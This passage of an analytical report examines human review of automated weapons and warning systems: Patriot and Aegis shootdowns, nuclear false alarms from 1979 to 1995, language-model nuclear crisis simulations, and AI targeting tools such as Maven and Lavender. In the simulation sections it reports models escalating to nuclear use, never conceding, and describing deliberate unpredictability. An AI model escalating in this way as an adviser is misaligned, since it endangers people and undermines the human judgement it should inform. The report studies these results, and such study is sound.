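| Software identifies tracks | Automatic identification mode | Identification doctrines that the crew can switch on separately |
| Software picks threats, people fire | Semi-automatic engagement mode | "Auto SM" doctrine |
| Software fires unless a person halts it | Automatic engagement mode | "Auto-Special" doctrine |
| Preferred practice | Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Training and doctrine favoured decisions by people |
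| Preparation of crews | Critics said it relied on rote drills and neglected judgement | A 1991 manual warned crews that the equipment might be faulty |

On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Patriot crews, by contrast, learned to react quickly and trust the system. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War reinforced the habit, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita. They add that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed an engagement against a misidentified track.

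John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for decades, concluded from this record that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. A crew that doesn't know when the software tends to be wrong has no basis for rejecting its recommendations, so r, the share of false alarms the crew rejects, is close to zero.

The Navy's scepticism did not reliably protect aircraft either. Under the 1991 manual, crews that got no correct IFF response and had little time "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that follows this advice distrusts the equipment but still fires when the equipment fails. To protect aircraft, the manual would have to require other evidence before a crew fires, even though waiting for it would sometimes let a real missile through.

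The comparison can't show which service's approach is safer. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita don't give the number of tracks each system examined, and the services faced different threats from different positions. The two losses to Patriot also came in one short campaign. The Gettysburg shootdown, a month after they published the study, was another failure by a Navy crew that made its own decision. Neither policy prevents mistakes, as the three researchers also conclude.

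### Training or design

Ding offers a rival explanation, which starts with how the software was developed, years before any crew used it. The US military usually bought software through a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, contractors design and build the system, and operators test it near the end, when changing the basic design is expensive. Ding argues that this process produces confusing displays, leaves weaknesses undiscovered and makes known faults too costly to fix.

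The Aegis display is his clearest example of a poor interface. In the 1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, pushed for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. His managers did not add it. Jaffe recalls that the Navy reviewed the written requirements and then returned for one meeting of a few hours.

People's memories of arguments they lost may be selective, but some evidence predates the shootdown. US government auditors published their report three weeks after it, but they had done their interviews between September 1987 and March 1988, so hindsight could not have shaped the answers. They found that crews in Aegis tests could work out roughly when a simulated threat would come, from which direction and of what type. Tests this predictable can't show how well people interpret an ambiguous aircraft during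 a battle.

In 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 US soldiers, because of a software fault that its operators could not have corrected. A timing error made the software's tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Engineers who had spent time with a battery in the field might have known that crews did this.

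Hawley supports much of this explanation. He tested an early Patriot interface so sensitive that, he said, an insect could have changed the settings by landing on it. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. He and his colleague Anna Mares traced the apparent failings of Patriot crews to decisions made years earlier by designers, testers, trainers and commanders. An Army project that began by examining the crews' vigilance after the 2003 losses also warned against blaming them too much.

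The two explanations differ mainly on how much better training could have achieved. Ding thinks that even experienced Patriot crews would have had too little time and information to override the system. This is persuasive for the ghost track, which appeared on screen as a ballistic missile, but less so for the Tornado, because the British inquiry thought that a short wait would probably have changed the software's classification, and a crew trained on false alarms might have waited.

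The following table suggests changes that might have broken each sequence. They are inferences from the accounts above, and nobody can test them.

| Aircraft lost | Change to equipment or settings | Change in what people did |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | An indicator of climb or descent, and an alert when a track number changes | Read the altitude again before firing |
| Tornado | Classification rules suited to the threats in Iraq | Wait for the flight path to develop |
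| F/A-18 over Iraq | Software that recognises ghost tracks | Leave automatic mode before readying the launchers |
| Flight 752 | A launcher that can't fire without approval | Realign the vehicle after moving it |
| F/A-18F in the Red Sea | Working IFF and data links | Tell the new watch about the fault |

Every row has an entry in both columns, so an inquiry that looks only at the crew will usually find a mistake. Ding counts more than 70 references to the captain in the 153-page Fogarty report and none to RCA. He says military operators usually staff such boards and tend to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. The Gettysburg investigation did document equipment faults, although it treated them partly as problems the captain should have understood and dealt with. Navy officers told reporters that the IFF problem turned out to affect Aegis ships across the fleet. They said the Navy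 had addressed both equipment and training since the incident, spending over $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies and starting 15 training initiatives.

However, design alone doesn't explain why an accident happened on one ship and not another, since other Aegis crews used the same kind of display without shooting down an airliner. The waterfall process also doesn't explain the difference between Army and Navy practice, because the contractors for both systems used it. The process makes mistakes easier to make, but a mistake leads to a shootdown only when combined with stress, poor training or bad luck.

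Ding's example of the alternative is the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers, an Air Force unit called Kessel Run, worked closely with users and fixed an overload within 12 hours. As he acknowledges, this was a single operation, and an error in a flight schedule has different consequences from an error in a missile battery. The case shows that developers can repair software quickly, but it is weak evidence that the same method would prevent shootdowns.

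### Shots correctly withheld

Inquiries work backwards from a wrongful shot. They can establish that a crew was tired, that a data link had failed or that the watch had just changed, but these things also happen when nobody fires at a friendly aircraft. Without records of those occasions, investigators can't tell how much each factor raises the risk.

Nobody publishes a count of the shots that crews correctly withheld, either. If Patriot's software presented friendly aircraft as missiles four times during the 2003 campaign, people or procedures stopped half of the errors, since there were two shootdowns. If it did so 200 times, they stopped 99 percent. The number of losses alone therefore doesn't show how effective human review was. Patriot radars locked onto friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near the batteries. This suggests many more errors than losses, but a radar lock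 is not a decision to fire, and nobody knows how many locks came close to one.

David Carlson, who commanded USS Sides in 1988, later wrote that he had watched the Iranian airliner approach and concluded that it was no threat. His ship, which had no Aegis system, did not fire. His correct judgement is known only because USS Vincennes shot the airliner down. Otherwise there would have been no inquiry, and the encounter would have been logged as uneventful.

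A collection of friendly-fire cases also leaves out the opposite error, which is failing to stop a real attack. The sailors on the Stark and the soldiers at Dhahran died because no defensive missile stopped the attack. A commander who read only about wrongful shots might make crews so cautious that more attacks got through.

Armed forces can track cases where crews held fire more easily than a port can, because an air force knows afterwards where its own aircraft flew. It could match those routes against the logs of its air defence batteries and count every friendly aircraft the software labelled as a threat, including those the crews did not fire on.

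## Missile warning false alarms and simulated crises

No government has launched a nuclear weapon because of a false warning, so researchers study near misses and simulated crises instead. The near misses involved real officers and real weapons, but only a handful are well known. Researchers can repeat a simulated crisis thousands of times, but the decision-makers in recent simulations have been language models with nothing at stake.

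### Two kinds of sensor

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), is the fullest official account of a missile warning system. In the US system, infrared satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars tracked the missile itself minutes later. Engineers call this combination dual phenomenology because each type of sensor responds to a different physical effect.

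Requiring satellites and radars to agree removes many errors, because few harmless events look like a missile launch to both. In October 1979, a radar mistook an old rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile launch, but the rocket body had no burning motor for a satellite to detect. An earlier false alarm came in 1960, when a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

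Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite warning could use up about half the warning time for an intercontinental missile. The Archive gives that time as 25 to 30 minutes with satellites and about 15 minutes with the older radars. Missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive much sooner.

The cross-check informed the judgement that an attack was under way, but officers could take earlier precautions on less evidence. They assessed possible attacks in conference calls at three levels:

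- A missile display conference linked the duty officers at four command posts.
- A threat assessment conference added more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started steps to protect US forces.
- A missile attack conference would bring in the president.

Alarms rarely rose through these levels, according to Hart and Goldwater's figures. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,850 display conferences, about seven a day, and 147 of them concerned possible threats to North America. Four events led to a threat assessment conference, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

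### November 1979: a training scenario on live displays

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to a National Security Archive summary. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. According to the Archive's 2012 account, software that simulated an attack for a computer test had somehow reached the regular warning display, and NORAD's commander later said that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

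The same false attack appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles. Officers in three places therefore saw matching pictures, all from one computer. The attack pattern gave them little help in recognizing the false alarm, since a training scenario is meant to look like a real attack.

The alarm reached a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president aboard. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group. That account says satellite data failed to confirm the attack after six minutes, while the group's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says the radar sites detected no missiles. Both could be true, since there were no missiles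 to detect. The second account adds that officers doubted the warning from the start because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might respond to a US alert with their own and start a chain reaction. An official could only say he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. NORAD later built a separate test centre with no electrical connection to the live system.

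### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines, because his instructions called for this on any indication of attack.

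According to Hart and Goldwater, the command posts rejected the warning within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. SAC and the Pentagon could check for themselves whether the sensors had detected anything, because they received data on submarine missiles directly from the satellites and a coastal radar as well as through NORAD. They had no direct feed from the radars that tracked intercontinental missiles.

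The alert continued to rise after the officers had stopped believing the warning. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also triggered routine precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

Engineers then changed the software to recognise the error if it happened again. The error recurred on 6 June, but the new software did not identify it immediately, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to the president. Some bomber crews started their engines again, but officers did not call a threat assessment conference this time, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

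SAC then told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data before readying the bombers. This moved the cross-check to an earlier step that was easier to reverse. NORAD also added a display of its outgoing messages, which its staff had not been able to see before.

One famous story from these alarms suggests that a person alone might not have stopped them. In a memoir quoted by the Archive, former defence secretary Robert Gates says that a military assistant, William Odom, woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning and reported first 250 missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back and was a minute from calling the president when Odom phoned again to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

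The Archive's 2012 account dates this call to November 1979, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* dates it to June 1980. June seems more likely because the hour fits, Odom wrote of monitoring a warning call that night, and the faulty chip could have produced the figure 2,200 by replacing zeros with twos. However, the chip could not have produced the figure 250.

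Hart and Goldwater also asked whether officers would recognise a real attack if erroneous data came first. Officers who spend the first minutes of an attack looking for a broken computer may respond too late. Officers successfully handled two false alarms in one week, but neither alarm tested that risk.

### September 1983 and January 1995

The public evidence on the Soviet and Russian alarms is weaker because it depends heavily on what participants said years later. Neither government has published an investigation comparable to the senators' report.

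On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. The satellite had probably detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and that he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars showed no missiles, but he had to report before they could have detected any. No public record shows that the alarm led Soviet forces to prepare for launch.

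Petrov made this judgement less than a month after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike. Petrov was an engineer, and he said colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack. If he was right, the outcome depended partly on who was on duty. But his superiors could have waited for radar data, so a different report would not necessarily have caused a launch.

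On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. Scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, but to the radar crew it resembled a missile from a US submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, a portable command terminal, for the first time. Within minutes, further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crew. Analysts disagree about how close the incident came to disaster, and some doubt that Russian leaders seriously considered a launch.

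### People or sensors

The four alarms began at different points in the chain, and this affected how much a second type of sensor could help.

| Alarm | Source of the error | Could a second type of sensor expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Simulated data on live displays | Yes, if officers checked the sensors directly |
| June 1980 | A chip in the equipment that sent messages | Yes, if officers checked the sensors directly |
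| September 1983 | A satellite that mistook sunlight for missiles | Yes, but only after several minutes |
| January 1995 | People who misread a real rocket | No, because both types could detect a real rocket |

In 1979 and 1980, people compared the warning with data from the real sensors, and their strongest reason to reject it was that those sensors had detected nothing. An officer who could see only the combined display would have had much less evidence for rejecting it. In 1995, the radar crew needed more tracking time and a message from Norway. The 1983 case was the only one in which a person rejected an alarm before independent sensors could confirm or refute it.

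Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that further false alerts were possible, but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. The political scientist Scott Sagan has criticised this confidence, arguing that officers might have reacted more strongly if a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of the alarms or if US-Soviet relations had been worse. Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, argued that the safeguards had weakened by the late 1970s, when war plans began to include launching missiles while an attack was under way.

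The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliation. It required evidence such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the country's leaders, after which a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders. Reflected sunlight could not have met those conditions, so the system was less vulnerable to that kind of false warning. But it left the final decision to those few officers, who could no longer consult anyone.

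The safe outcome of all four alarms is weak evidence about the risk. If each had carried a 50 percent chance of causing a launch, all four would still have ended safely one time in 16. A false alarm that started a nuclear war would not appear on a list of near misses, and secrecy hides some of those that ended safely. For example, the public did not learn of a third false alert in the spring of 1980, on 28 May, until the Archive published its documents in 2012.

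### Early simulations with language models

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but language models could still influence the advice those people receive. Researchers have therefore placed models in simulated crises and measured how much the conflicts escalated.

In an influential early study in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, each of which controlled eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. The nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, which the researchers scored by severity. They ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios. All five models showed some initial conflict escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), although peaceful actions were more common. Most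 of the models took violent or nuclear action in rare cases.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) used a similar format to test ways of restraining one small model that had no safety training. The study did not measure whether the nations achieved their other goals, so a model that always did nothing could have looked like a success.

Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play through a fictional US-China crisis in teams, and had OpenAI's models simulate such teams. The options did not include nuclear weapons. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their answers changed with details of the scenario. The models also failed to reproduce how different kinds of people would behave.

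### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

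Payne measured escalation on a ladder of 30 actions, scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for full strategic nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself. The table shows how often each model reached three of the thresholds.

| | Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | Threat of strategic nuclear attack (850 or more) | Full strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
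|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when it was losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, including threats, the other reduced its level of conflict only 25 percent of the time.

Deadlines mattered most for GPT-5.2, which crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of its appearances without a deadline and in all of those with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details.

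Press coverage focused on a higher figure. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives 95 percent both for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and for games with tactical nuclear use. The lower figures in the table are compatible with this because a game counts even if only one of its two players uses a weapon. Counted per player, the rate of tactical use was about 76 percent across all 42 appearances.

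The rules also made the outcomes more severe. To represent accidents, the software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more severe one, but never with a milder one. GPT-5.2 reached full strategic war twice, both times because this rule replaced the actions it had chosen, which were scored at 950 and 725. Only Gemini chose full strategic war, and it did so once.

Payne also assigned personalities to the leaders. Gemini's responses described its unpredictability as a tool, which Payne compares to President Nixon's "madman theory". But the instructions had described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so these responses may partly reflect the role Gemini was assigned. The games had no human players for comparison, and Payne's paper had not been peer reviewed when Live Science covered it in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

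### Repeated questions and changed wording

Payne played few games with each pairing of models, so chance could have affected the results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency by asking eight models every question five times, which produced 380,560 answers across 151 scenarios. In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose between not escalating the conflict, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

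The models threatened or used nuclear force in 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of their answers. Nuclear use alone stayed below 2 percent for every model. On average, the models threatened or used nuclear force in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This difference may reflect real differences in the states' nuclear policies rather than bias.

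A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked each question only once would not see these differences. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models in four languages to advise a nuclear-armed player in the last round of a board game. The opponent could not retaliate, and a nuclear launch guaranteed victory. Each model answered 30 times in each language for each of three scenarios.

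When the player was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Telling it to write out its reasoning in English raised the English rate to 93 percent. When it was asked the same question in English but told to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 percent. Five other models recommended launching in most runs regardless of language.

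GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, and its results show how much the task matters.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a state through a crisis with no deadline | 17% of appearances |
| Payne | Lead a state through a crisis with a deadline | 100% of appearances |
| Touchent | Advise a player who wins by launching and faces no retaliation | 93–100% of runs |
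| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a real state | Under 2% of answers |

The measures differ because a long game offers many chances to use a weapon and a single question offers only one. None of these percentages is a general estimate of how likely GPT-5.2 is to recommend a nuclear strike. The model also faces no consequences if it is wrong, and a prompt to win a game may lead it to treat the launch as a move in that game.

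None of these simulations tests how a model would handle a false warning. In Payne's accidents, the opponent did take the more severe action, but there was no attack behind the 1979 and 1980 alarms. A closer test would give a model the changing numbers from the June 1980 displays and sensor data showing no attack, and mix in records from simulated cases in which the attack is real. Researchers could then count the false alarms the model accepted and the attacks it dismissed.

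## AI targeting support in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Armed forces already use language models within larger decision support systems to help choose targets in wars. Outsiders know more about the software than about how people approve the strikes, because most accounts come from officials, contractors and anonymous officers who each saw only part of the process.

### From sensor to strike in Maven

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI software for targeting. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, and the data company Palantir is its main builder. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes how the system works, based partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

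US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Maven can take in drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written documents, and it shows them on one map. Image-recognition software puts a yellow box around each possible target, and people check the labels. When a user selects a target, Maven uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, according to the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

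Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, writes that a request to strike goes up the chain of command for approval. A person is therefore involved in the decision to fire, but much of the earlier work is automatic. An analyst who looks only at the software's yellow boxes may miss whatever it failed to label, including signs that civilians are present.

Maven has used Claude as its language model. Claude's maker, Anthropic, has since been in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use. A former technology chief of the project said language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. If some of those detections are wrong, the pattern may be wrong too, and a user who reads only the model's summary has no image to compare it with.

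Public accuracy figures are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 report that put Maven's accuracy at about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and at less than 30 percent in bad conditions. A single percentage doesn't distinguish missed targets from false identifications. The software may also have improved a good deal since then. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that changing weather was degrading an algorithm and worked with its developers to fix it.

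### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven, made by Probasco in August 2024, is that about 20 people using it matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It concerns the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. These began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

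Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The interviewees are anonymous, and many had helped build the system. Probasco gives no test results alongside the claim and doesn't define the "performance" that the smaller cell matched. It could mean the number of targets processed, the time per target, or the share of targets that were correct. She didn't need to settle this in a paper about how the military developed the software, but the claim can't support conclusions about accuracy.

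Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, later wrote that AI "apparently" helped reduce the team to about 20 people in the war with Iran, although the figure comes from exercises held years before. CSIS calls the comparison the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity. It also says Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement, but gives no error rates.

Probasco also reports that army leaders hoped to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally and each decided alone, they would have 72 seconds per decision. If two of them had to agree on every target, each could spend 36 seconds on it.

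### The school in Minab

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures quoted by Al-Monitor (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in a video reported by DefenseScoop that AI tools cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds. He also said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. In April he said that humans were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

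On the first day, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* gives a toll of more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 adults, according to the US television station KEYT. The school's land had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound.

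According to press reports in March, a preliminary US military inquiry found that the United States was responsible for the strike and had relied on outdated target data. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but by mid-October the Pentagon had not released the report and said the investigation was ongoing. The more detailed account below comes from other outlets' reports of what unnamed officials told Bloomberg.

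Satellite images had shown changes at the site for almost a decade, including a dividing wall, separate entrances and a playground. An intelligence analyst noticed some of them as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as military when planners compiled the targets that Maven would help prioritise. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the proposal, and that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout.

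If five reviewers each had an independent, even chance of noticing the error, all five would miss it only about 3 percent of the time. These reviewers seem to have started from the same record, so their approvals were much weaker corroboration. Nobody has published how many other errors the reviewers caught, so one error that got through among a thousand targets doesn't prove that review was worthless.

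Central Command had also cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and the team did not review the site. Such teams map where civilians live and work, so its review might have added information from outside the target record.

AI's role in the strike remains disputed. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. The later Bloomberg account said heavy reliance on AI contributed to the strike, because some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame.

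These accounts are compatible, because the software may have worked as designed while its users relied on a check it did not perform. That would be an error of omission, like those in the 1999 flight experiment. Palantir later added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that these functions have already found some anomalies.

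Nobody has established that AI first proposed the school as a target. Amnesty International USA complained that officials had released no information about this, and noted that Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether the military had used its software to select targets. Journalists can't easily find out because, according to the national-security site Lawfare, Project Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years.

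Legal responsibility doesn't depend on the answer. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and the town of Lamerd. Its report is not binding, and the White House dismissed it. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

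### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures to strike, while its Lavender system rates people by how likely they are to be militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the military's target-generating software had produced 100 targets a day in Gaza, where analysts had once produced 50 a year.

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and worked with AI targeting. They said that Lavender gave almost every person in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 and at its peak marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army had approved its use after a check of several hundred marked people found that about 90 percent belonged to armed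 groups. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been marked wrongly.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. The officers said they mainly checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This let them detect when a phone now belonged to a woman, but not when the software had wrongly marked a man.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could have reviewed 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. Sixty officers, each working as many shifts, could have spent 20 minutes on each name. If the account is right, the reviews were short more because of a choice about staffing and pace than because of a limit set by the enemy.

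The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions and the military's own rules. The dispute is partly about wording, because software that cross-references sources can also produce a ranked list of people.

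The 20-second claim remains unconfirmed. The six officers could know how they and their colleagues worked, but not what happened across the entire army, and they had an interest in blaming the system or their superiors. The military's spokespeople could know the rules, which don't establish how long an officer looked at a name. The military has not published its approval logs, which could settle the matter. Human Rights Watch separately examined four Israeli digital tools used in Gaza and concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, but this finding doesn't establish how long officers spent on each name.

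The choice of confidence level may explain more of the errors than the officers' haste does. The officers said the number of marked people kept changing because it depended on where commanders set the bar for a Hamas operative. Suppose a stricter bar would have marked 20,000 people, 5 percent of them wrongly, and a lower bar marked 37,000, 10 percent of them wrongly. Of the 17,000 people added by the lower bar, 2,700, or 16 percent, would be wrongly marked. The overall error rate therefore understates the risk to the people added. An officer who sees a name without its rating can't tell whether the lower bar added that person.

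### Delta

Ukraine's Delta system mainly gives its users a shared digital map of the battlefield, showing reports from drones, satellites, other sensors, soldiers and allied intelligence. Units can open it on ordinary computers and tablets. Volunteers and military engineers developed Delta, and the government formally approved it for the country's defence forces in February 2023. Ukraine's defence ministry has said that AI software called Avengers, which analyses drone video, detects about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. That figure does not measure how many detections people checked or rejected.

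In Ukrainian descriptions of Delta, people decide what to attack. Much less is publicly documented about who must confirm a symbol before a gun crew acts on it, or how old the sighting may be. The term "human approval" could cover very different practices. A crew watching its target on live drone video can see for itself whether a vehicle is a tank or an ambulance, while a crew firing at a symbol placed on the map an hour earlier depends on whoever placed it there.

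### Sparing civilians or striking faster

Armed forces argue that better information can protect civilians. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If a target took 100 minutes and software cut collection from 97 minutes to seven, an analyst could use the same 100 minutes to examine one target for 93 minutes or ten targets for three minutes each. Examining one target for longer would probably spare civilians, while examining ten would produce ten times as many targets with no more analysis of each.

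Software can also detect changes that people miss. A tool that compared old target records with recent satellite images might have flagged the wall and playground in Minab. The strike is therefore evidence for using AI to check targets, as well as for caution about relying on it to find them.

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) accepts that such tools can help prevent violations of the laws of war, but she worries that they turn the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage into arithmetic. One example is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a number of expected civilian casualties that commanders use as a threshold for approving strikes. A software estimate just below the cutoff can look like permission to strike, although the legal test is whether that harm is excessive for the particular target. Dorsey acknowledges that armed forces used such numbers before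 AI, but argues that software applies them faster and to far more strikes.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It argues that an armed force can't use time pressure created by its own choice of method to excuse skipping precautions. In the Minab case, officials said the collapse of negotiations had left only days to assess more than 1,000 targets. Planners may have had a good reason to strike air defences and missile launchers quickly, since a delay could have led to deaths, but that reason doesn't apply equally to every building on the list. However, a moratorium would also cover software that recommends removing a target from the list, unless states exempted it.

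In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways identify a gap in US policy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that only recommends targets, because officials presume that such software preserves human judgement. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a named person to be accountable for each engagement, and operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. These requirements are easier to adopt than a moratorium, but "carefully" doesn't specify how much time or evidence each review needs, so the reviewers of the Minab target might have said that they had been careful.

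Counting civilian deaths alone cannot settle any of these arguments. If software halved the share of strikes that wrongly hit civilians but allowed ten times as many strikes, wrongful strikes would rise fivefold. An armed force that claims a humanitarian benefit would need to publish both its rate of wrongful strikes and its total number of strikes, and show that the circumstances were comparable.

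### Signs that review is real

Five variables help to distinguish real review from automatic approval:

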